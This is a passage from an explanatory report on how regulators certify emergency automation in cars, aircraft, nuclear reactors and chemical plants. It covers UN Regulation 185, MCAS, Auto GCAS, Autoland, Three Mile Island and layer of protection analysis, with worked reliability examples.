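The regulation addresses the problem Bainbridge described by requiring the car to monitor the driver. If the driver looks away for about five seconds, the car must issue a warning, which becomes stronger if the driver doesn't look back. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a stop. A driver who repeatedly ignores the warnings can't use the system for the rest of the journey. Amendments since 2025 allow some systems to start manoeuvres on motorways, such as lane changes, without the driver requesting them.

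This weakens the distinction between Levels 2 and 3 in an emergency. Both kinds of car stop if the driver doesn't respond. But a Level 2 system is not required to handle a sudden hazard, so its driver doesn't get the ten seconds during which a Level 3 car is responsible for driving.

### Regulation 185: a safety case instead of a fixed test

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two texts on automated driving systems that perform the whole driving task, including in vehicles without a driver. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval. Global Technical Regulation 26 has similar content but comes under a separate agreement that also includes the United States and China.

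Neither Regulation 185 nor the global regulation was binding law at that point. A notification of 30 July 2026 from the United Nations (2026) still calls Regulation 185 a draft. Unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months, it will be adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. Each country has to start its own procedure to adopt the global regulation. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country may decide that it can't incorporate the text, but it must notify the World Forum of the reason in writing. China is further along. Its representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that its national rules build on the draft and add more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

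Both texts set a general standard rather than a list of distances and speeds. Automated driving systems must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the regulations rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on three other requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*.

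*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the draft global regulation. The evidence must combine simulation, track tests and tests on public roads. The authority judges whether the simulations are credible and can demand demonstrations, audits or more tests.

The maker also needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks. Auditors check this system, and UN News (2026) reports that it must cover the vehicle's full life cycle, from development until it goes out of service. After sale, the maker must monitor how its vehicles perform and report the results to the authorities.

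The rules on users deal with the same difficulties as the Level 3 regulation. One provision concerns whether the person has looked at the parts of the scene that matter for driving, which is a stricter test than whether their eyes are open. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a proposal from April 2026 to define these parts as the mirrors, side windows, windscreen and instruments. One glance would be enough in some situations, and several would be needed in others.

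If the system can't continue, it has to fall back to what the regulation calls a "mitigated risk condition", usually a stop. "Mitigated" is more accurate than "minimal" because a car stopped in a motorway lane or a tunnel can still be in danger. Override is harder to regulate with a single number because some of these vehicles have no driver's seat. Where a person can take over, the maker has to show that the interaction between user and system is safe, which includes justifying in the safety case whose command prevails.

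In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, supports the requirement that makers explain a system's limits to users. It insists that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. It also points out that a vehicle's ability to drive doesn't show that an ordinary owner will know how to operate the system. The regulations rely largely on the maker's evidence to show this.

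The older rules assume a driver too, so the World Forum has had to revise them. Its expert groups listed 93 proposed amendments for adoption in June 2026, some of which were still under review when listed.

### What each approach can catch

Fixed tests are good at finding cars that brake too late or too weakly. Every maker faces the same test, and anyone can see whether the car passed. The American standard also lets testers choose any speed within a range and drive the car in any way beforehand, which makes it harder for a maker to build a system that recognises the test. The PARTS results suggest that performance in such tests is related to crashes on the road. But a car could pass all of them and still brake for the shadow of an overpass, because the test track has no overpass.

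A safety case can expose a design weakness that no track test would trigger. A reviewer who asked what happens when a sensor fails would have had good reason to object to MCAS, which relied on a single sensor. But the method depends on the maker's assumptions, such as Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would react, and on the regulator's willingness to challenge them. A car's safety case needs similar assumptions about ordinary drivers, who have no training for the system. Carmakers' controllability ratings under the ISO 26262 standard raise the same problem.

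The safety case also fits awkwardly with American law, because federal vehicle standards must be stated in objective terms. Deciding whether a car is "free from unreasonable risk" takes much more judgement than deciding whether it touched a target in a test. A maker that certifies its own cars would also be judging its own safety case. The United States could still require makers to submit a safety case or report incidents without making either a pass-or-fail standard.

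Monitoring after sale can find faults that are too rare to show up in tests. If a system braked dangerously once in 50 million km, a 1,000 km test programme would have a one in 50,000 chance of encountering the fault. In a fleet of 100,000 cars, each covering 15,000 km a year, it would occur about 30 times a year. However, the first people exposed to the fault would be ordinary road users. The data also have to include near misses, because the police have no crash to record when a driver corrects a bad steering movement in time.

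Someone then has to act on the reports, which can be slow. NHTSA's Freightliner inquiry was still open after more than three years. Regulation 185 at least requires the manufacturer to collect and report such evidence, so the regulator doesn't have to rely on drivers' complaints.

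## How are aircraft with emergency automation approved?

To get an aircraft approved, its maker lists what can go wrong, judges how bad each failure would be, and shows the aviation authority that the worst failures are rare enough. This method is harder to apply to emergency automation because the maker has to assume how the pilot will react to a failure, and the authority has to judge a system that acts only when the flight is already in danger.

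### Severity, probability and software

The guidance sorts failures into four classes. A minor failure adds slightly to the crew's work, and a major one clearly reduces safety margins. A hazardous failure could kill a few people or leave the crew barely able to cope, and a catastrophic one would probably destroy the aircraft. The table shows roughly how often American guidance allows each class to occur per flight hour and the level of software checking required for each.

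| Class | Large airliner | Single-engine aircraft up to 6,000 lb (2,700 kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000, level D | 1 in 1,000, level D |
| Major | 1 in 100,000, level C | 1 in 10,000, level C |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million, level B | 1 in 100,000, level C |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion, level A | 1 in a million, level C |

No single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

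The software level sets how much work the developers must do. At level C, their tests must run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The rules prescribe careful work rather than a failure rate because nobody can measure a failure rate for software as they would for a pump. Software doesn't wear out, and a programming mistake gives the same wrong result whenever the same conditions arise.

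Light aircraft get looser limits on equipment failure because their pilots face larger dangers. LeClair and colleagues quote an FAA estimate of one fatal accident per 10,000 hours in restricted visibility. A device that fails catastrophically once in a million hours adds about 1% to that rate. Holding it to the airliner limit could make it too expensive for most owners, including owners whose lives it would save.

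### The pilot's part in the calculation

How severe a failure is depends on how the pilot responds. If an autopilot pushes the nose down and the pilot disconnects it at once, the passengers may hardly notice. In certification tests, test pilots deliberately cause autopilot faults and normally wait after recognising each one before they correct it. They wait three seconds in cruise and one second during an approach, when a pilot should be paying closer attention. The manufacturer has to show that the aircraft stays safe despite the delay.

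The pilot also needs a reliable way to take control back from the autopilot. On a large airliner, each pilot must have a quick disconnect control, and pushing against the autopilot must not create a hazard. The guidance for light aircraft accepts either a quick disconnect or an autopilot weak enough for the pilot to overpower. It classes a failed disconnect switch as only a major failure, presumably because the pilot can still overpower the autopilot.

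The approval of MCAS, the 737 MAX software that pushed the nose down in response to a false sensor reading, relied heavily on assumptions about how pilots would respond. According to the NTSB, Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as major. It assumed that pilots would easily recognise the movement, counter it with the ordinary controls, and immediately trim away the extra force. FAA guidance allowed this, and called for manufacturers to treat high control forces after a failure as short-lived because the pilot would act at once to remove them.

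The severity rating mattered more than the failure rate. Boeing's records of false stall warnings suggested about one bad sensor reading per ten million flight hours around take-off. That is one-hundredth of the limit for a major failure and about equal to the limit for a hazardous one. Had the failure been rated catastrophic, the rate would have been a hundred times too high, and the design would also have broken the single-failure rule, because one bad sensor was enough to cause the failure.

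The assumed reaction also made the failure look small. MCAS moved the tail by 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds, so a pilot who began trimming after three seconds would have had to counter less than a third of that movement.

Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but reproduced only the tail's movement, without the faulty sensor that would cause it or the other warnings the sensor would trigger. The pilots therefore had one problem to diagnose in an aircraft that was otherwise working normally. The three crews who met the real fault faced several problems at once, and the NTSB found that each crew responded differently and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

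A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry, cited by the NTSB, had already found the available methods for assessing human error unsatisfactory.

### What has changed since the 737 MAX

The NTSB made seven recommendations in September 2019. It asked the FAA to require Boeing to reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that might accompany a failure, and to require the same of other manufacturers of large aircraft. It also asked for validated methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and for displays that show a crew which problem to deal with first.

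Boeing's own fix came sooner. Shepardson (2019) reported that, under the redesign the FAA described to Congress, MCAS can't operate if the two angle-of-attack sensors differ by 5.5 degrees or more. They differed by far more than that on the accident flights.

In December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that changes an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. The law also barred the FAA, starting two years later, from certifying new large aircraft without a modern alerting system that ranks warnings for the crew. Two more versions of the MAX could not meet that deadline. In 2022 Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add an extra source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence a false stall warning.

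FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) changed the general rules for large aircraft. AIN's *FAA Updates Cert Requirements for Safety Systems* (2024) explains that it mainly targets latent failures, which are faults that stay hidden until something else breaks. Suppose that a main system fails once in ten million hours. Its backup fails once in 100,000 hours, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours. By the end of that interval, there is a 1% chance that the backup has already failed unnoticed. Both are then lost at a rate of

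0.01 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁹ per hour,

which meets the limit for a catastrophic failure. The new rule also limits the chance of the hidden fault to one in 1,000, so mechanics would have to check the backup every 100 hours. An aircraft can no longer fly for long periods one failure away from disaster merely because the combined figure looks good.

The rule deals more with hidden faults than with how surprised pilots respond. The FAA's current guidance on system safety, *AC 25.1309-1B*, discusses crew actions but does not provide the validated test method that the NTSB wanted. Such a method would need pilots who don't know what is about to happen, and test pilots in a simulator nearly always expect something.

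### A proposed route for Auto GCAS on light aircraft

The July 2024 roadmap by LeClair and colleagues proposes how a manufacturer could certify an automatic ground collision avoidance system for small single-engine aircraft. The FAA sponsored the roadmap, but it is not FAA policy. The team included test pilots and engineers who had worked on the F-16 and F-35 versions of the system. The proposal builds on a 2017 revision of the rules for light aircraft, which sets safety outcomes and lets the manufacturer propose how to meet them.

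The paper's central idea is functional independence. The collision software would send commands to an autopilot that the FAA has already approved, rather than move the control surfaces itself, and the autopilot would carry them out at its normal rates and within its normal limits. Faulty software could command an unnecessary climbing turn, but it could not drive the controls to their stops. The paper therefore argues that a wrong activation should initially be classified as a major failure, and that software level C is enough. This argument would fail if the software were built into the autopilot's own monitoring, because one fault could then disable both the command and the check on it.

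A failure classed as major can become more severe when the pilot cannot see the terrain. If the system activates wrongly in daylight, the pilot can see that there is no hill and disconnect it. In cloud, the pilot has to check other instruments first and may mistakenly disconnect the system when there really is a hill. The roadmap classes a wrong activation that creates a danger of collision as hazardous, and takes most of its limits from the guidance for TCAS, the system that keeps aircraft apart.

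| Event | Proposed class | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance activation, cruising at least 1,000 ft above mountains | Minor | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Nuisance activation, flying continuously at 500 ft over mountains | Minor | 1 in 10 flight hours |
| Wrong activation that creates a danger, away from airports | Hazardous | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Wrong activation that creates a danger, near an airport | Hazardous | 1 in 10,000 flight hours |
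| System tries to avoid the ground and fails | Catastrophic | 1 in 1,000 |

Not all of the borrowed numbers are suitable. The limit is ten times looser near airports, where pilots are close to the ground and have the least room to correct a wrong manoeuvre. The roadmap proposes that the system suppress most activations near runways, but this would also remove protection during take-off and landing.

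The last limit makes sense only as one failure in 1,000 activations, which is how the worked example uses it. In the TCAS guidance, the figure means that the equipment may fail to do its job once in 1,000 flight hours. Applied to failed attempts to avoid the ground, that rate would allow ten failures for every fatal accident that light aircraft now have in restricted visibility.

### Counting the crashes the system causes

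Even a system that sometimes causes a crash can make flying safer overall. The risk ratio, which the authors also take from traffic collision avoidance, measures this:

R = (N + U + I) / B.

B is the number of collisions expected without the system. N is the number the system was never designed to prevent, for example because it switches off when the landing gear is down. U is the number it tries to prevent and doesn't, and I is the number it causes. A ratio of 0 would mean no collisions, 1 would mean no benefit, and anything above 1 would mean that the system does harm. (The roadmap's text describes the fraction upside down in one place, but its formula is this one.)

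Take an invented fleet that would have 10 ground collisions per million flight hours without the system. Three of them are outside the design, and the system fails in a tenth of the other seven, so N is 3 and U is 0.7. Suppose that dangerous wrong activations occur at the proposed limit for flight away from airports, or 10 per million hours, and that pilots disconnect in time in 19 cases out of 20. Then I is 0.5 and

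R = (3 + 0.7 + 0.5) / 10 = 0.42.

The system prevents 58% of the collisions. At the looser limit for flight near airports, I rises to 5 and R to 0.87, so most of the benefit disappears.

The result also depends on how dangerous the flying was to begin with. Viola (2026), in testimony to a US Senate aviation subcommittee, put the fall in the rate of fatal terrain accidents in light aircraft at about 80%, thanks to displays and portable devices that show the terrain. If the invented fleet started with 2 collisions per million hours instead of 10, the same system would perform like this:

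| Dangerous wrong activations per million hours | R with 10 collisions at the start | R with 2 collisions at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 2.87 |

In the bottom right case, the system would nearly triple the number of collisions. LeClair and colleagues call the accident rate unacceptably high even with terrain warnings fitted, so they interpret the record differently from Viola. Both can be partly right, because a display helps a pilot who looks at it but not one who is disoriented or unconscious. Disoriented or unconscious pilots may account for most of the remaining accidents, but a limit on wrong activations should be based on today's accident rate, not an old one.

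The ratio counts all deaths equally, although the people a system kills may have been flying safely until it acted. For this reason, the paper calls for a lower rate for failures that create a danger than for failures to escape an existing one.

### How late is late enough?

The roadmap uses the time safety margin, the time a pilot has left to recognise the danger and begin a recovery. US Air Force testers regard more than 8 seconds as routine, less than 4 as medium risk and less than 2.5 as high risk. They require a trusted automatic recovery below 1.5 seconds. According to the roadmap, nobody has validated these thresholds statistically, and they apply to alert test crews who are diving on purpose.

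The roadmap accepts, for civilian pilots, activation with 4 to 10 seconds left, whereas the designers on the F-16 treated activation with more than 1.5 seconds left as a nuisance. Light-aircraft autopilots normally command less than 2 g, so they need more room, and the system may well interrupt an alert pilot in a mountain valley. The flight tests suggested that a choice of escape paths partly makes up for the gentler maneuvers.

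The roadmap then has to set the success rate. One version of its requirement compares the system's chance of success with the average pilot's chance of crashing at that point. If the pilot would crash once in 1,000 times, a system that worked twice in 1,000 would pass. The comparison that follows is clearly the intended one. It requires the system to fail less often than the pilot would, so with the same figures the system would have to work more than 999 times in 1,000. That is demanding because an average pilot with several seconds left usually recovers.

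The team tested an experimental version on a research aircraft with a commercial autopilot and automatic throttle, running NASA software. In 53 sorties totaling 61.3 flight hours, it avoided terrain in re-creations of real accidents and caused few nuisance activations, including at 500 feet. The trial also found critical deficiencies in the software, which is a good reason to flight-test such a system before approving it.

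Sixty-one hours are too few to confirm the proposed rates. Even with no nuisance activations, they would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about one per 20 hours, while the goal is one per 1,000. Confirming the limit for dangerous wrong activations would take about 300,000 hours without a single one. LeClair and colleagues therefore rely on large numbers of simulated flights, whose reliability is limited by the quality of their terrain data. They report that nearly all the serious faults first found in the military versions came from inaccurate, corrupted or missing parts of the terrain map.

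Autopilot height limits are another obstacle. The manual for one common autopilot in the Piper Cherokee tells pilots to disengage it below 800 feet, or below 200 feet on approach. A system that prevents ground collisions would often have to act below those heights. One proposed solution is an exception for emergency functions, like those that other protection modes already have.

The roadmap also recommends ending the manoeuvre differently. The F-16 gives control back as soon as it is clear of the terrain, whereas a light aircraft would normally keep climbing on the heading at which the danger ended until the pilot disconnects the system. This suits a confused or unconscious pilot better than an immediate return of control, although the climb could take the aircraft into cloud or ice.

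The roadmap was meant to lead to an FAA advisory circular. The FAA has paid a university to evaluate a version of NASA's software tuned for a light aircraft, but there is no public sign that the agency has adopted the proposed limits or approved such a system.

### From advice to automatic avoidance

The roadmap's best precedent is the connection between TCAS and the autopilot. At first, pilots had to disconnect the autopilot and fly each TCAS instruction by hand.

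The guidance assumes that pilots take five seconds to respond, and TCAS issues its instruction 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest. A typical instruction is to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. With 15 seconds left and a five-second delay, the aircraft gains about 250 feet, ignoring the time needed to establish the climb. An autopilot that started at once would gain about 375 feet. It would also avoid the common human error of pulling too hard and climbing into the path of a third aircraft.

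In 2009 European regulators approved an Airbus function that lets the A380's autopilot follow TCAS collision-avoidance instructions. The American standards body RTCA covered this function in its 2010 autopilot standard, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published a separate standard for it in 2014. Pilots can still disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre themselves.

Connecting TCAS to the autopilot let the autopilot carry out the instruction, but didn't change how TCAS chooses it. Regulators could therefore rely on years of experience with TCAS advice. They would have less experience to rely on for Auto GCAS on light aircraft, because existing terrain warnings sound much earlier than an automatic recovery should begin, and pilots often ignore them.

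### Why the FAA could approve Autoland

An airliner that routinely lands itself in fog needs duplicated equipment, because a failure close to the ground would turn a normal flight into a crash. Garmin's Emergency Autoland, used in small aircraft, has much less duplication. LeClair and colleagues explain that regulators relaxed the redundancy requirement because an emergency with no pilot able to fly is very likely to end in catastrophe if nothing intervenes.

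Suppose the only pilot of a small aircraft passes out once in a million flight hours, and no passenger can land it. If Autoland fails in one of every 100 landings, it reduces deaths from this cause by 99%. No authority would accept one crash in 100 landings on ordinary flights. The relaxed standard is therefore defensible only if the system almost never starts when a healthy pilot is flying and that pilot can easily cancel it. An unwanted activation would expose people to this higher risk of a crash for no reason.

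The first approvals of Garmin Autoland, in 2020, included the single-engine Cirrus Vision Jet. Aviation Week's *FAA OKs Garmin Autoland For Cirrus Vision Jet* describes a button on the cabin ceiling that lets passengers start the system. In February 2026 the HondaJet Elite II became the first twin-engine jet with FAA approval for Autoland, according to AIN's *HondaJet Elite II Receives FAA Nod for Emergency Autoland* (2026). In October 2024 it had gained an automatic throttle, which Autoland needs to control speed on approach. Honda finished the certification flights in October 2025, as 50SKYSHADES's *HondaJet Elite II certified by FAA* (2026) reports.

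Each new aircraft type needs its own approval because Autoland has to land and stop that particular aircraft. The software can carry over from one type to another, but landing speed, brakes and response to gusts differ. Honda is also seeking approval outside the United States, according to FLYING's *HondaJet Elite II Certified for Emergency Autoland*.

Approval also involves pilot training. The same month, Honda asked the FAA to revise the report that sets out training for HondaJet pilots so that it covers the optional system.

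### Components that learn from data

Auto GCAS, TCAS and Autoland all follow rules or calculations that engineers can inspect. A neural network that finds a runway in a camera image learns its behaviour from training examples, and the ordinary software levels don't suit it. Its program is little more than a long series of multiplications, so a test with a single image may run every statement. That would meet the level C test requirement without showing whether the network can find a runway in fog.

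The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in describing an alternative, which it calls learning assurance. In guidance published in March 2024, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the component will work, show that the training data cover them, test it on separate data, and detect inputs outside those conditions during flight. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but not yet advanced automation, which acts with little or no human supervision. A learned system that rescued an unconscious pilot would probably count as advanced automation. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first formal specifications on the subject, which build on this guidance.

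In July 2024, the FAA published a roadmap for the safety of artificial intelligence. It distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning in use. The FAA proposes to start with the first kind in less critical roles. Manufacturers can't yet use the roadmap as a means of compliance.

SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard since 2019, numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. It was still a draft in 2025. Its first version focuses on machine-learning components that developers train in advance and then freeze, so that the authority examines the same component that flies.

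Testing alone leaves a lot of uncertainty about how often a runway detector fails. If a detector makes no mistakes on 10,000 independent test images, this shows with 95% confidence that it errs on fewer than about three images in 10,000. At ten images a second, it could still make about 11 errors an hour. Designers therefore have to combine many images and compare the result with another source, such as satellite navigation. Neighbouring images look alike, so errors tend to cluster, and averaging removes fewer of them than it would if they were independent.

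Run-time assurance can get around some of this by using a simple monitor to check the learned part. The NASA software in the light-aircraft trial used this structure. An Auto GCAS could also monitor a learned autopilot and pull the aircraft away from the ground, because it has its own map of the terrain. Run-time assurance is much harder when the learned component is the only source of information. If a camera system misses a glider that carries no transponder, the monitor has no other way to detect it.

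## How much do nuclear and chemical plants rely on the operator in an emergency?

Aircraft makers may assume that a pilot corrects a fault within seconds. Designers of nuclear plants have long assumed that operators do nothing useful in the first minutes of an accident, so the equipment has to protect the reactor by itself. Chemical companies fall in between, since they may count on an operator to answer an alarm in their safety calculations, but only for a limited share of the protection.

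### How a reactor shuts itself down

A reactor protection system is separate from the controls that operators use in normal running. It measures quantities such as neutron power, coolant pressure and coolant flow. If a reading passes a preset limit, the system shuts the reactor down without operator action. Engineers call this a trip. In most pressurised-water reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. A trip cuts the power to the magnets and the rods fall in within a few seconds, so a power failure also shuts the reactor down.

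Many plants measure each quantity with four separate channels and trip when any two of them agree that the limit has been passed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a channel has a 1 in 100 chance of failing to respond to a real emergency and a 1 in 1,000 chance of reading falsely high at any moment. The system misses the emergency only if at least three channels fail, which has a probability of

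4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 4 in a million.

A false trip needs two false readings at once, which has a probability of about 6 × 0.001², or 6 in a million. Voting therefore reduces both false trips and missed emergencies. Tripping whenever any one channel indicated an emergency would make missed emergencies even rarer, but false trips would be about 700 times as common.

These figures assume that the channels fail independently and that everything after the vote works. *Issue 75*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes two failures in February 1983 at the Salem plant in New Jersey. Each time, the protection system sent its signal, but neither of the two breakers that cut power to the control rods opened, and operators had to shut down the reactor by hand. Poor maintenance had worn the same part in both breakers. The manual switch also triggered a second release mechanism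 in each breaker, which the automatic signal did not use. The NRC later required the automatic signal to trigger both mechanisms.

A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.55a(h), makes standards from the engineering body IEEE binding on American nuclear plants. According to the NRC, plants with construction permits from 1971 to May 1999 must meet either IEEE 279 or its successor, IEEE 603. The NRC quotes IEEE 279 as including the "initiation and completion of the protective action" in the protection system's job. The system is therefore latched, meaning that once the action starts it has to finish, and only a deliberate step by an operator can return the equipment to normal.

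The standard also requires a way to start each protective action by hand, and no single failure may disable it, according to guidance from the AEC, the NRC's predecessor. Operators can therefore shut the reactor down even after a single failure, but they can't easily stop it from shutting down. The designers of Auto GCAS had the opposite priority, but the main cost of an unnecessary reactor trip is money.

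The International Atomic Energy Agency's reactor design standard, SSR-2/1, sets similar requirements but binds only the countries that adopt it. It requires designers to prevent operator actions that would defeat the protection system, without counteracting correct ones in an accident. Equipment can't always tell these actions apart, which mattered in the accident at Three Mile Island.

### Three Mile Island

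A reactor trip stops the chain reaction, but the radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at about 6% of full power at first and 0.5% after a day. The fuel can still melt after a successful shutdown if the reactor loses its cooling water.

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened to lower it, and the reactor tripped within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A light in the control room showed that the valve's electric power was off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut.

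The emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident, pushing water into the reactor at 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) a minute. About two and a half minutes later, the operators cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. They were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the reactor's water under pressure. They had been trained not to let it fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. The level was rising because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the tank. The operators should have realised from the falling pressure that the reactor was losing water.

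In the first 100 minutes of the Three Mile Island accident, the reactor lost some 32,000 gallons of coolant, or about 320 a minute on average. The automatic injection flow was about three times that rate, but the operators reduced it to less than a third of the rate of loss. The President's Commission concluded in its *Report Of The President's Commission* that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the injection alone, even with the valve stuck open.

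The rule that a protective action must run to completion did not help, because the pumps had already started as designed and the operators then deliberately overrode them. Removing their authority over the pumps would have prevented this accident. But operators sometimes need to stop injection, for instance after a false start, when continued pumping could force open the relief valves and create a leak. The commission also criticised the NRC for concentrating on large pipe breaks, in which nobody could mistake the loss of water for an excess.

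In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor similar to Three Mile Island's, also cut back injection while a relief valve was stuck open. They noticed the valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was at only 9% power, so the fuel was unharmed. An engineer at the manufacturer wanted to warn other plants, but no warning reached the crew at Three Mile Island. The crew of Lion Air 610 likewise never learned how the previous crew had stopped MCAS.

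After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC required control rooms to show whether a relief valve is open, rather than whether it has power. It also required them to display how far the water is from boiling. Operators may now reduce water injection only when several readings, including that one, show that the core has enough cooling. New emergency procedures start from symptoms such as falling pressure, so a crew can keep the core cool before it knows what has broken. The NRC still applies "Additional TMI-Related Requirements" when it reviews protection systems. According to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the American nuclear industry's trade body, NEI, the commission also recommended accredited training institutions for operators. Simulators that copy a plant's own control room became standard.

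### Time available and time required

Some accidents still require a person to act, for example by switching to a second water supply when the first runs low. A plant's owner may count on such an action in the safety analysis only after showing that the crew will have enough time for it. The time available runs from the start of the accident to the last moment the action would still work. The time required covers noticing the problem, diagnosing it, choosing the procedure, carrying it out and waiting for the equipment to respond.

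Suppose a leak will uncover the core unless the crew starts a backup pump within 30 minutes. The first alarm sounds after 2 minutes. The crew needs 9 minutes to diagnose the leak, a worker needs 5 to reach and open a valve, and the pump needs 3 to deliver water. The total time required is 19 minutes, which leaves a margin of 11. If smoke or a locked door doubles the worker's time, the margin falls to 6. The estimate should come from slow crews as well as typical ones, for the same reason that carmakers should not rely on average takeover times alone.

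Designers of nuclear plants traditionally assume that operators do nothing in the first few minutes of an emergency. American analyses have often used 10 minutes, while German and British practice has been 30. Westinghouse designed the AP1000, a large reactor that relies on gravity and natural circulation for emergency cooling, to need no operator action for 72 hours after the accidents it must withstand. Operators at all these plants may act sooner, but the safety analysis must show that the plant stays safe even if they don't.

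Reactor designers assume that operators will take no helpful action for a set period after an accident begins. This gives the crew time to think, which makes a hasty mistake less likely, but it does not protect the reactor from harmful actions during that period. The operators at Three Mile Island cut back the injection of emergency cooling water less than five minutes after the accident began, well within the periods that designers assume.

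### Testing the whole control room

Measuring each step separately can miss problems that appear only when a crew does everything at once. The NRC therefore reviews how an applicant designed the control room and the work in it, using the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711; O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012). The review starts with how the designer divides tasks between people and machines, then covers staffing, displays, procedures and training.

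*Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) sets out a method for this validation, which comes near the end of the process. Trained crews who did not help design the plant work through simulated emergencies in a full copy of the control room. The scenarios include failed sensors and displays as well as accidents. Evaluators set the pass criteria beforehand, such as keeping the core covered or finishing a credited action in the time available. They also record workload and how well the crew understood the plant's condition, mainly to explain why something went wrong.

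Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS left out the false warnings that came with a bad sensor. Validation of a nuclear control room should catch that kind of omission, because the crew has to face the whole set of alarms. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. But the crews in validation tests expect trouble, as test pilots do, and applicants can afford to test only a few crews, so a rare mistake may never appear.

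### Protection layers in chemical plants

The process industry, which includes refineries and chemical plants, uses the international standard IEC 61511 for its automatic shutdown systems. American and European safety inspectors treat the standard as good practice. Companies usually apply it through layer of protection analysis, in which an analyst estimates how often something goes wrong, lists the independent layers that would stop it from causing harm, and multiplies that frequency by each layer's chance of failing.

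Take an invented petrol tank that could overflow.

| Event or layer | Frequency or probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Level control fails during filling | 0.1 a year | Once in 10 years |
| Operator fails to answer the high-level alarm in time | 0.1 | Once in 100 years |
| Automatic shut-off valve fails | 0.01 | Once in 10,000 years |
| Spill ignites with someone nearby | 0.1 | Once in 100,000 years |

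The result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵ deaths or serious injuries a year, or one every 100,000 years. If that is the company's target, the design just meets it. Without the operator, the company would need a shutdown system that fails only once in 1,000 demands.

IEC 61511 limits the credit for any layer that runs on the ordinary control system, including most alarms, to a tenfold reduction in risk. This is equivalent to nine successes in ten, even if the operator is trained. An owner who wants more credit has to build the alarm to the same standard as an automatic shutdown, and the person answering it is still the least reliable part. Many companies give no credit if the operator would have less than about ten minutes to respond. Without these limits, an owner could avoid installing an expensive automatic valve by assuming that its staff would respond reliably.

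Operators can find it hard to succeed on even one demand in ten during an emergency. Before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. An analyst who assumes a single alarm in a quiet control room would not foresee this workload.

The multiplication also requires independent layers. Suppose that half the control failures in the example come from a stuck level gauge that also feeds the alarm. In those cases the alarm never sounds, and the frequency becomes

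0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) × 0.01 × 0.1 = 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year,

or about once in 18,000 years. This happened at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005. A gauge stuck while a tank was filling, so the alarms that depended on it stayed silent. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but workers had left it inoperative after a test because they did not know that it needed a padlock to hold it in its working position. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded.

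Plants must sometimes bypass a shutdown system to test or repair it. If the valve in the example were out of service 1% of the time, about three and a half days a year, and filling continued without extra precautions, its chance of failing would rise from 0.01 to about 0.02, and the accident would happen about twice as often. IEC 61511 requires owners to protect bypass switches with keys or passwords and to plan other safeguards for the time the system is off. A reactor with four channels handles this more easily, because one can be out of service while the other three keep voting.

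Operators sometimes bypass interlocks to get a process running, not just for maintenance. In 2008, workers at Bayer CropScience's plant in Institute, West Virginia, bypassed an interlock that should have kept a pesticide out of a vessel until the solvent inside was hot enough. The heater was too weak to reach that temperature, so they had trouble starting up without the bypass. The vessel exploded and killed two of them. Locking a bypass switch gives little protection when the people with the key need the bypass to do their job.

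### Reactors that need no operator

A reactor's size largely determines how much it needs its operators. Three Mile Island's Unit 2 produced about 2,770 megawatts of heat at full power, so one day after shutdown it was still producing around 14 megawatts. A 10-megawatt microreactor would produce about 50 kilowatts at that point, and some designs can lose that much heat through the vessel wall without pumps. Microreactors are factory-built reactors for uses such as remote towns and military bases, where a full control-room staff might cost more than the electricity is worth.

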